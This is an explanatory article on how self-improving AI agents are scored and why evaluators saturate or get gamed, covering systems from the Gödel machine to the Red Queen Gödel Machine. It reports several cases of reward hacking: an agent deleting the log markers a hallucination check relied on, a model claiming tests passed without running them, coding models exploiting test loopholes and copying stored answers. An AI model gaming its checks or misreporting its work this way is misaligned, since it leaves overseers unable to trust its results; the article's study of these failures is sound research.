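# Improving the evaluator together with a self-improving AI agent

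## How self-improving agents are scored

A self-improving agent is an AI system that repeatedly changes its own code, prompts or weights and keeps the changes that score higher. Whatever produces the score is the evaluator. It can be a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, or another AI model that reads the work and grades it. Most of these agents consist of a large language model plus ordinary software that lets the model run commands, edit files and use tools. They have got furthest in programming: as Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) note in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, they hold the best open-source results on benchmarks for coding agents. (A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them.)

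The loop is short:

1. The agent proposes a change to itself, such as a new prompt or a rewritten tool.
2. The changed version attempts a set of tasks.
3. The evaluator scores the attempts.
4. A selection rule keeps the new version or discards it.
5. The loop repeats, starting from a version that survived.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls this pattern "evaluate-and-select" and uses $R(A, \tau_i)$ for the outcome of agent $A$ on task $\tau_i$, where the tasks are $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$. In the simplest case, the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The selection rule can be to pick the version with the highest score, but it can also use weighted random sampling, keep old versions in reserve, or take novelty and cost into account.

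The score is the only signal in this loop of whether a change was a good idea. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods of this kind on six models, using over ten million model calls. The proposals included helpful changes, but the scores were so noisy that selection did no better than chance at telling helpful changes from harmful ones, and errors accumulated from round to round.

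### Editing the software, training the model

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into the model's weights, which are the billions of learned numbers in its neural network, and the scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Scaffold changes are quick and easy to undo, while weight changes take longer, use more computing power and alter the model's behaviour broadly.

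The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of a scaffold edit. Its first version could only view or replace whole files. It rewrote its editing tool to view chosen lines and replace a single string of text, while the underlying language model stayed the same.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that helps update its own weights. The model receives new material and writes its own training data from it, sometimes with settings for the training run. Training on that data updates the weights. The updated model then takes a test, and its score is the reward used to train the model to write better training data. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights behind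 them without any training. The edits made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had never seen.

If a bad score lets a poor version through in a scaffold search, someone can still delete that version. In training, the score guides the update itself, so scoring errors end up in the weights.

### What produces the score

Coding research relies mainly on executable tests. The agent changes some software, the tests run, and each one passes or fails, so nobody has to interpret the result. But a test covers only the behaviour its author thought to check, and code can pass every test while being too messy for any maintainer to accept. In a blog post on their work, Iacob and colleagues point to FrontierCode, a newer benchmark built to measure this.

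A proof checker is stricter. It verifies every step of a formal proof against fixed axioms and rules, so it rejects wrong proofs. But it cannot confirm a true statement that has no proof from its axioms, or tell whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

Many tasks have neither tests nor formal proofs. Work on these tasks can be scored by a learned reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments to give each piece of work a numerical score. Its scores tend to become unreliable once the agent produces work unlike any of the model's training examples. Developers usually train the reward model once and don't update it, as *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) observes. It is then a frozen evaluator, meaning that it does not change while the agent improves using its scores.

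The other answer is to give a general language model grading instructions and have it judge the work. This is cheap and works on nearly anything, including essays and scientific papers, but the judge shares the blind spots of the models it grades. Iacob and colleagues describe a known case in which model reviewers accept AI-written papers more readily than human-written ones. Researchers call it self-preference when a model evaluator favours machine-written work, especially its own.

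The field an agent works in often limits the choice among these scoring methods. Ren and colleagues compare fields by the feedback they offer: software gives clear passes and fails, games give wins and losses, and scientific research gives results that are costly and noisy.

### Three uses of data

Scores are also misleading when the same tasks are used for too many purposes. A careful experiment divides its tasks into three sets, as Iacob and colleagues describe. The agent studies its results on the training set to decide what to edit. Results on the validation set determine which versions are kept. The researchers use the held-out test set only at the end, to measure the resulting agent.

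*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) reports what happens when the first two sets are the same. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks, the selection score rose to 100%, but the same agent scored 66.7% on the test. With separate validation tasks, the test score was 67.3%, so separating the tasks hardly improved the agent on this benchmark, but it kept the selection score meaningful. *DarwinX* (2026) found a gap of almost the same size with an agent that evolves the software around a model. Its score during the search rose from 0.505 to 1.000, while its pass rate on held-out tasks was 68.3%. At 1.000, the evaluator can no longer show which version is better. This is saturation, in which an evaluator gives good and better candidates nearly the same score.

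Such gaps can be avoided. *AIRA_2* (2026), which studies machine-learning research agents, fixed the search tasks from outside and hid them from the agent. Test performance then kept rising throughout the run, and using separate tasks instead of the search tasks for the final choice made little difference. In earlier work where results declined, the agents had reported their own scores on data splits that shifted during the run. The comparison suggests that some of what looked like overfitting came from inconsistent scoring.

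In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set aside validation tasks only in the two domains where the agent was learning to judge (reviewing papers and grading mathematics), because AI judges overfit their training data more easily. They also warn that even when the test tasks are hidden, an agent can game the training tasks by raising its score without improving the work the score is meant to measure.

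### From proofs to benchmark scores

The systems in the rest of this story descend from an idea that avoids benchmarks altogether. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will pay off. The program has two parts at the start, a routine that acts in the world and a proof searcher. The searcher works through pairs, each made of a candidate rewrite and a proof. It is looking for a proof of one particular theorem: that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Utility here is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life,

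$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right],$$

where $s$ is the machine's state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, $T$ the end of its lifetime, and $\mu$ the possibly unknown probabilities that govern the environment. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the rewards, the environment and the program's own code. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything in the program, the proof searcher included.

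The option of leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search and finding something better later, so the machine does not accept a small gain today if waiting is worth more. However, it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and for real AI systems that is nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent. The tool may help or it may confuse the model, depending on how the model was trained, and no axioms settle that in advance. The hardware stays fixed, as does the standard of proof for any given rewrite. Each rewrite is judged by the utility function and axioms already in the program, not by any it would introduce.

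The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, but it tests changes on a coding benchmark instead of requiring proofs. It starts from one coding agent and, in each round, picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. On SWE-bench, a collection of repair jobs in real Python projects, the resulting child first attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. A child that passes over 40% and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

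A low score does not keep a child out of the archive. The child only has to run and still be able to edit code. The score affects its chances of becoming a parent, together with the number of children it already has. Zhang and colleagues spell out a similar rule for their later system. An agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{mid})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

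where $\alpha_{mid}$ is the average score of the three best agents. An agent exactly at that average with four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A childless agent that scores ten points lower gets about 0.27, so the search picks the weaker agent nearly three times as often. This generosity has a purpose. The ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20% to 50%, includes two versions that did worse than their parents.

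The Darwin Gödel Machine does not change its language model, its benchmark, its archive rules, its method of choosing parents, or the hand-written procedure that turns test logs into instructions for the next edit. The design also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state, that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is better at improving itself.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found limited support for it. After each run, they checked how well the measure used to guide the search had predicted the best score among each agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA, another agent that edits its own codebase.

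The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the share of tests passed across the clade. Suppose agent A passes 6 tasks of 10 and its two children pass 3 each, so its clade passes 12 of 30, or 40%. Agent B passes only 4, but its two children pass 7 each, so its clade passes 18 of 30, or 60%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores B higher, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine would score A higher. It chooses between agents by Thompson sampling, a method that mostly picks promising options but occasionally tries others. It can also test agents one task at a time, while older systems tested every new child on a batch of tasks.

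The clade measure reached a correlation of 0.778, but this figure gives more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, its lead over SICA on those tasks shrinks to 0.512 against 0.444. The final agents also scored closely, at 56.7% against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks out of 60. The saving in computing time is more convincing, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231. Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of clade potential would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, under assumptions that include that proofs use no resources and tests are repeatable. Still, the clade score is a new way of adding up the same passes and fails, while the tests, the model's weights and the search rules stay fixed.

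HyperAgents, the system in *Hyperagents*, addresses a different fixed part, the procedure for modifying the agent. Getting better at programming may well help an agent rewrite its own code, but getting better at reviewing scientific papers does not. Zhang and colleagues therefore put a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, into one editable program, so the meta agent can also modify itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. During the runs, it wrote itself a tracker for scores across generations and a memory for lessons learned.

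In one experiment, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on the test tasks, and HyperAgents scored 0.710. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning the correct format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted by hand scored 0.590, and its difference from HyperAgents over five runs was not statistically significant. Moving parts of the system to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics, gave better evidence that it had learned how to improve. Over 50 rounds of search, the test score rose by 0.620 when only the meta agent was carried over, compared with 0.100 when only the task agent was.

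Even here, the program cannot edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. It also cannot change how parents are chosen, except in a side experiment where, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the system's own selection rules beat random choice but not the hand-made rules. Zhang and colleagues keep these parts fixed for safety, to prevent gaming and to make runs comparable, and they list this restriction among the system's limitations. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts the quality of feedback among the field's central constraints. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob and colleagues bring the evaluator into the search, so it can change along with the agent.

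## What goes wrong when the evaluator never changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same benchmark throughout each run and did well on it. Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark of coding exercises in several programming languages. The full system also beat two cut-down versions. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so the part making the changes never improved, and the gains soon tapered off. The other kept no archive and always modified its latest agent, so a single bad edit made later progress harder.

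Some of the improvement carried over to benchmarks and language models not used in the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With a newer language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the starting agent scored 19.0% with the same model. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. A fixed evaluator can therefore produce real improvement, including some that it does not measure.

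### A perfect score with the fault still there

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a fault in the language model. In very long sessions, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text. In one example, it wrote that all the tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, first for avoiding this fault and then for using real tools throughout. Their software added special markers to the logs whenever the agent really used a tool, so the same markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call.

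After 150 rounds, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as removing invented tool use from the output. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications. Against its instructions, it had removed the markers that the check looked for, so the check could no longer detect the fault, which remained. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

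*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates gaming caused by a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing from gaming caused by an environment that has bugs or gives the agent too much access. Designers have to revise the rule in the first case, and fix the bugs or restrict the agent's access in the second. The missing markers are closer to the second case, because a stricter scoring rule that relied on the same editable logs would have been just as easy to fool.

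### Saturation: scores that no longer separate agents

Suppose a search has ten agents that all score between 98% and 100% on a benchmark of 50 tasks. Each task is worth two percentage points, so every agent has passed either 49 tasks or 50. The usual estimate of the sampling error in a score $s$ on $n$ tasks is

$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

which comes to 0.0198, or about two points, for a score of 98% on 50 tasks. The whole spread between the ten agents is about one standard error. An agent that passed 49 could easily have passed all 50 with a slightly different choice of tasks.

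Now suppose one of the ten really is better. In the long run it would pass 99% of such tasks and the other nine would pass 98%, so it would make half as many mistakes. A selection rule that takes the highest score and breaks ties at random would pick this agent about one time in six, compared with one time in ten for picking blindly. The benchmark would need more than 1,100 tasks for a difference of one percentage point at this level to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

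In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of estimate into a measure of saturation. They divide the gap between the best model and the fifth-best by the standard error of that gap. If the result is $R$, their index is $e^{-R^2}$, which is close to 1 when the leading scores are too close to tell apart. They also replace $n$ with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. If the best of the ten agents passes 50 tasks and the fifth-best passes 49, the index is 0.87, which counts as high saturation on their scale.

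They applied the index to 60 widely used language-model benchmarks and found 29 saturated, with higher rates among the older ones. Most of these benchmarks test models on text, so the figure is only a rough guide for agents. Iacob and colleagues saw the effect in a long agent search with a fixed evaluator. The population grew strong enough that every candidate looked about the same, and the search stalled.

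Scores can also bunch together at the bottom. In *The Verification Horizon*, a study of reward design, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) points out that an evaluator that gives everything a low score may stall training even when it is right about the flaws, because there is almost no variation to learn from.

### Gaming: scores that separate agents by the wrong thing

When agents game their evaluator, their scores may still differ widely, but the top agent got there by exploiting the evaluator rather than by doing better work. This problem tends to get worse as the search or training continues. Early on, the easiest way to score higher is often to do the work better, so score and quality rise together. Later, real improvements become harder to find, and exploiting any flaw in the evaluator becomes an easier way to raise the score. The score then keeps rising after quality has started to fall, which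 researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. They measured whether the solutions were correct with a complete set of tests that was not used in training. The pass rate climbed to 0.86 on the incomplete tests, but on the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, nearly 65% of solutions met the researchers' definition of cheating, which was passing at least 80% of the incomplete tests and less than 10% of the complete ones.

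This happens partly because a pass/fail check rewards a wrong answer that passes as much as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training against such a check favours the wrong answer despite the equal rewards. It also cites earlier experiments in which stronger optimisation and more capable models could widen the gap between the score and the intended goal.

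The same thing happens with software tests that were not built to be leaky. The Qwen Team trained a coding model with and without a monitor. The monitor read the full record of each attempt, including commands, file edits and network use, and cut the reward when the agent had used a shortcut such as looking up the original fix. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of tasks | Without monitor | With monitor |
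|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The model trained without a monitor has a pass rate almost eight points higher than the model trained with one, but its share of tasks solved without shortcuts is twenty points lower. The training curves show that, without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of tasks solved without shortcuts dropped sharply late in the run.

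Agents sometimes game an evaluator without any special training to do so. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that gained credit on a benchmark by finding stored answers and copying them. They were caught because they passed a test case that was, by accident, impossible to pass honestly. Training can make gaming more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and a version with further reinforcement learning cheated 13.9% of the time. The survey treats this result as only suggestive because it covers one family of models, and it warns against combining different kinds of gaming into a single rate.

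### The argument for changing the evaluator

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection favours the changes that score higher.
2. A fixed evaluator's scores depend on only some of the differences between agents.
3. So selection does not favour improvements that make no difference to the score.

The opening premise roughly describes the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps low-scoring agents, but higher-scoring agents still have a better chance of having descendants. The premise about fixed evaluators is also hard to dispute, because every test suite leaves some behaviour unchecked and every judge has blind spots.

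Qualities outside the score can still improve. The agent from the SWE-bench run got better at Polyglot because both benchmarks require many of the same skills. An unmeasured quality improves if it goes along with the measured ones. If it is unrelated to the score, it can get better or worse, and if it gets in the way of a higher score, selection works against it. Readable code is a plausible example of a quality that selection works against, if writing it takes time the agent could have used to pass more tests.

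The case for changing the evaluator also assumes that, as agents improve, a fixed evaluator stops detecting the differences that matter. Saturation is the simplest case. A test that separated weak agents well may not distinguish between strong ones. Gaming can have the same effect, because a more capable agent may find shortcuts that its predecessors never tried.

The Qwen Team draws the strongest version of this conclusion, that no fixed reward stays effective while a model keeps improving. The team had already removed several known leaks from its training tasks, such as later versions of the code in the project history. The agents still retrieved finished solutions in 4.3% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The team therefore kept updating the monitor. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked through recent attempts for new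 shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list for the next stretch.

However, the experiment compared this updated monitor with no monitor. Monitoring helped a great deal, but measuring how much of the benefit came from the updates would require a third run with a frozen monitor.

Zhang and colleagues propose evolving the Darwin Gödel Machine's set of tasks along with the agent, so that self-improvement no longer depends on a single objective.

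### Could a fixed evaluator be good enough?

Some hard benchmarks, however, do last for years. About half of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were not saturated, and those curated by experts held up better. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. The Darwin Gödel Machine stopped at 50% on SWE-bench, so a lack of harder tasks did not hold it back.

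A benchmark may stop being useful much sooner when a search spends every round trying to raise the score on it. DarwinX went from about half marks to full marks on its search tasks in a single run. Making tasks harder does not prevent gaming either, and sometimes a task is hard because it is broken. When the Qwen Team sorted coding tasks by how often a model solved them, the tasks it never solved were much more likely to be faulty, with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions.

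People can also write new benchmarks, but that still means changing the evaluator, so the only disagreement is about who should change it. This approach works as long as people can keep up, and Iacob and colleagues observe that new benchmarks from the large AI companies now saturate within months. Writing a new benchmark also means choosing what to value, as two harder coding benchmarks from 2026 show. DeepSWE, which rewrites its tasks so that models cannot rely on memory, favoured OpenAI's GPT-5.5. FrontierCode, which tests whether a project could accept the code, favoured Anthropic's Claude. *Make Benchmarks Live Again* notes that simply making tasks harder can also shift a benchmark towards skills it was never meant to measure.

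A new evaluator can also be worse than the old one. The Qwen Team wrote five successive sets of instructions for an AI judge that compares complete software projects. With the first set, the judge picked the project that did best on real tests 57.9% of the time. By the fourth set, the figure had risen to 67.4%. The fifth added more detailed rules, and the figure fell to 59.6%. Someone has to check a replacement against results they already trust, whoever writes it.

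The best argument for keeping an evaluator fixed concerns exact checkers. A proof checker is as reliable with a strong prover as with a weak one, and someone can always pose a harder theorem. Once an agent has proved every theorem on a list, someone has to add harder ones, but the checker can stay the same. In formal mathematics, then, much of the case for changing the evaluator is a case for changing the tasks instead.

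Software tests fall short of that ideal because they run code that the agent wrote. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats all submitted code as possibly hostile. Its checker rebuilds the program from source and runs it without permission to change the reward or read the expected answers. The checker also shuts down everything the agent left running before it calculates the score. Individual tests need careful scoring too. In a task about laying out web pages, a program could get most elements partly right by always giving the most common answer, so the checker gives credit for an element only if every value is correct.

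Outside mathematics and code, exact checks are often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, reports that evaluators agree with the truth much less often once the reward can't be checked mechanically. It ranks learned evaluators below executable ones because learned evaluators are also models, and an agent can game them.

### Old tricks under a new evaluator

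Replacing a flawed evaluator does not necessarily remove what the agent learned from it. Beigi and colleagues tested this by copying their coding model at about step 180, when 40% of its solutions were cheats, and training each copy further with a different evaluator. They did not tell the copies about the change.

For three of the copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. The model moved to whichever loophole remained, and 60 steps later that loophole accounted for 85% to 91% of all cheating. A further copy got its rewards from the complete tests. Its cheating dropped from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, so a good replacement evaluator quickly changed the model's behaviour.

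But the model still knew how to cheat. The researchers showed it a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and why. It showed a good grasp of all three points on about 73% of them, almost the same as before the switch. After 80 steps with the complete tests, the researchers switched back to the incomplete ones. Cheating passed their 25% threshold again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The knowledge faded only in a copy of the model that received random rewards, which are useless for teaching anything else.

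These results come from coding problems with a few loopholes that the researchers already knew about, and the training changed the model's weights. In a scaffold search, by contrast, someone can delete the code that carries out a trick. The results are still evidence against treating a new evaluator as a complete fix. If it shares a weakness with the old one, an agent trained on the old one may exploit that weakness almost immediately.

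### A separate evaluator for the results

Ren and colleagues advise against using the same judge to drive the improvement and to measure it at the end, because the agent will probably have adapted to that judge's biases. They recommend a different set-up for the final measurement, such as a more capable model or different grading criteria. They also suggest repeating the runs and comparing the judge with exact checks or human reviewers on part of the work. The test tasks should, in their view, be private or written after the language model's training data ends.

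In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the complete tests served this purpose. Without them, the run would have looked like a success, with a pass rate of 0.86. The Qwen Team's figures are less reliable here because the same kind of monitor cut rewards in training and decided which solutions counted as free of shortcuts. A shortcut the monitor could not recognise would have earned full reward in training and then counted as honest work in the results. The drop from 28.6% to 0.6% therefore covers only the kinds of cheating on the monitor's list, and a monitor built by someone else might find more.

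*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding jobs, uses two sets of tests for every task. The agent can see one set, which checks each feature on its own. A hidden set checks the features in combination. In a database task, for example, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping data separately, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. The benchmark measures gaming by the difference between the two scores. Some of that difference could come from failures that don't involve gaming, since combining features is harder than building them one at a time.

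The judge used for the final report also needs testing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that was tuned on a small set of examples and showed much higher agreement on that set than in general. *EvalSafetyGap* asks researchers to state whether the agent could inspect the tests, how many times they ran it, how they decided what counted as cheating, and whether the cheating continued after they closed the loophole.

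A separate evaluator stays separate only while nobody uses its scores to select results. If a team runs twenty searches and publishes the one with the best final score, the team has used the final evaluator for selection too.

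## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: holding the evaluator still, then replacing it

The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves agents and their evaluators in the same search. Iacob and colleagues published the method in June 2026 and have since revised it. The name comes from a 1973 hypothesis in evolutionary biology that a species must keep adapting just to survive because its competitors keep adapting too (University of Cambridge, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, 2026). The hypothesis is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay where she is.

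The evaluator that scores the agents does not change all the time, however. The search runs in epochs, which are stretches during which the evaluator stays fixed, and a better evaluator can take over only between them. Each epoch follows the same steps:

1. The search freezes a copy of the evaluator now in use, the incumbent.
2. It edits agents, and the frozen copy scores their work.
3. The same edits also produce new evaluators, the challengers. The search tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels.
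4. At a checkpoint, the challenger with the best record on the anchor takes over if its record beats the incumbent's.
5. After a replacement, the search deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, and the next epoch begins.

### Agents and evaluators in one workspace

The search method comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which grows a tree of agents and rates each one by the results of its whole clade (the agent and its descendants). In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, each node in the tree is a workspace, a shared codebase that contains several agents with different roles. The experiments pair a writer of scientific papers with a reviewer, a coder with a code reviewer, and a writer of olympiad proofs with a grader. A meta-agent edits the whole workspace, including its own code, and the agents can reuse each other's code. The only code the meta-agent cannot edit is the software that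 schedules the tests and records the scores.

Every workspace has its own reviewer, but the frozen copy scores the papers of all the writers in the archive. This separation matters because one meta-agent edits both the writer and the reviewer. If a workspace's own reviewer scored its papers, the easiest way to raise the score might be to make that reviewer more lenient, and the workspace would climb the ranking without better papers.

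The reviewers in the workspaces are the future challengers, and their scores come from the anchor. For paper reviewing, the anchor is a set of papers with known accept or reject decisions, half of them accepted. The writer has no anchor because there is no list of correct answers for writing a paper. Iacob and colleagues call roles like the writer's evaluator-dependent.

The utility of a workspace $a$ is the plain average over its roles,

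$$U_j(a) = \frac{p_{1,j}(a) + \dots + p_{K,j}(a)}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of roles, $p_{r,j}(a)$ is the expected pass rate of role $r$, and $j$ records which evaluators are in use. If the frozen reviewer accepts 40% of a workspace's papers, and the workspace's own reviewer agrees with 80% of the human decisions, the utility is 0.6. Better writing and better reviewing both raise it. To keep the two in balance, the search picks a workspace and then tests whichever role has the fewest results so far.

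After $N$ evaluations, the search adds a workspace whenever the archive holds at most $N^{0.6}$ workspaces. The main runs have a budget of 12,288 evaluations, enough for roughly 280 workspaces averaging 43 evaluations each. Training and validation tasks stay separate here too. Writers have no fixed set of answers to split between training and validation, so they produce separate papers for each.

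### The case for a stable evaluator

The search ranks agents by comparing scores collected at different times, which is fair only if all the scores use the same standard. Because the evaluators improve throughout the run, always scoring with the newest one would mix scores based on different standards.

Suppose agent A writes ten papers early in a run and a lenient judge passes eight. A strict judge then replaces the lenient one. It passes five of ten papers by a new agent, B, and would pass only three of A's. A search that compares the recorded pass rates without accounting for the change of judge would favour A, at 80%, over B, at 50%, although B is better by the current standard.

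More testing corrects the mistake slowly. If A writes ten more papers and the strict judge passes three, A's record becomes 11 out of 20, or 55%, which is still ahead of B. At that rate, A falls behind only after more than 15 strict tests. Meanwhile, the search keeps using its budget on A and its descendants. A's eight easy passes also count towards every one of its ancestors, because the search rates agents by clade.

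Converting the old scores to the new standard would not work either, because two agents with the same old score can have different new ones. A's eight lenient passes would become three strict ones, but another agent's eight might become seven.

Evolution can work without holding predators still while their prey adapts because natural selection keeps no archive of past results. An animal competes with whatever is alive at the time, and its ancestors' victories over slower rivals don't count in its favour. The search does keep old results and can return to an old agent at any time, so old and new results must be comparable.

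A changing evaluator causes a related problem in training, where the reward guides each update to the model's weights. A higher reward may mean that the answer improved or that the judge is scoring more leniently, and training reinforces the answer in either case. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, keeps its judge frozen for this reason. Freezing it also made the experiment easier to interpret, because only one of the two models was changing.

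*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a statistical version of the argument. It trains two models in turn: a generator that writes grading criteria and a judge that applies them. Each update relies on a limited sample, so its direction is partly noise. When the criteria are fixed, the noise in the judge's updates comes only from its uncertainty about the right verdict. The generator's updates, made against a fixed judge, also contain noise from differences between sets of criteria. Holding one model fixed keeps at least one source of noise out of the other's training.

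*UnifiedPlayers* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, fixes the material its rewards are based on for one block of updates and refreshes it before the next. It also considers how far a model can move within a block. If the average KL divergence between the model's old and new outputs (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is at most $\delta$, the average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. For $\delta = 0.02$, the probability of any kind of output changes by at most ten percentage points on average. The training method discourages larger moves but does not rule them out. A search that edits code has nothing comparable to discourage large changes. A single edit can change everything an agent does, and the frozen evaluator may then have to judge work unlike any it has judged before.

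The original Gödel machine uses its current utility function to evaluate every proposed change, including changes to the utility function itself. As Schmidhuber explains in *Goedel Machines*, this stops it from switching to a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards. The Red Queen Gödel Machine instead uses the anchor to choose the next evaluator, without input from the current evaluator.

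There is still a case for replacing the evaluator eventually, because the longer an epoch lasts, the more time agents have to saturate or game the frozen copy. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, compare their compromise to a good teacher, who holds the level steady until the student has mastered it and then raises it.

### What the theory guarantees within an epoch

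The formal version of "holding still" is a stationarity assumption. Take a workspace $a$, one of its roles $r$ and a task $d$, and let $j$ be the current epoch. The agent produces a piece of work $X$, and the evaluator gives it an outcome $O$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

$$X \sim P^{j}_{a,r,d}, \qquad O \sim K^{j}_{r,d}(\cdot \mid X).$$

$P$ gives the probability of each thing the agent might produce, and $K$ gives the probability that the evaluator passes it. Both are assumed to stay the same throughout the epoch and not to depend on earlier results. The evaluator can still give different verdicts on the same output. For example, a judge can pass a certain borderline paper 60% of the time, as long as that probability stays at 60% until the epoch ends.

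Every workspace therefore has a fixed pass rate on every task, and so a fixed utility. All the scores in the archive are evidence about these same quantities, and with balanced testing, a workspace's average result approaches its true utility as tests accumulate. The epoch is also an ordinary search with a fixed evaluator, so the theorem about the Huxley-Gödel Machine applies to it. That theorem requires repeatable trials, which Wang and colleagues define as trials whose expected outcome does not depend on when they take place or what happened before.

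The theorem assumes the search has access to the true potential of every clade, but the real search has only estimates. Within an epoch, the theory therefore shows that the problem is well defined and the evidence is consistent, but not that the search will find the best agent in the time available.

The theory does not guarantee progress from one epoch to the next, because each new evaluator brings a new utility function, and success under one function does not imply success under another. If the first and third evaluators in a run prefer agent A to agent B, while the second prefers B, the search could correctly move from A to B and then correctly move back to A. Iacob and colleagues state that their results put no limit on the number of replacements or on the loss from deleting evidence, and do not show that the system approaches the best pair of agent and evaluator.

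Replacing the evaluator also makes scores hard to compare across epochs. If the best writer's acceptance rate falls from 60% to 40% after a replacement, the writing may be worse, the reviewer may be stricter, or both. The researchers therefore take the best writer from each epoch and compare them afterwards using a fixed panel of outside reviewers. Evaluators are easier to compare across epochs because the anchor stays the same for the whole run.

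### When the evaluator changes without warning

Iacob and colleagues concede that the stationarity assumption cannot strictly hold in practice. Their main runs use commercial models on the provider's servers, so they can freeze an evaluator's instructions and code, but the provider can still update the underlying model. Unreliable tools, hardware variations and unrecorded changes to prompts can also break the assumption.

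*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change a provider can make. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider alters the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings around it. In product drift, the provider removes the model or puts another one behind the same name. Either could turn a lenient judge into a strict one halfway through an epoch. The search would then mix lenient and strict scores, as in the example of agents A and B, and would not delete the earlier ones because it had not replaced the judge itself.

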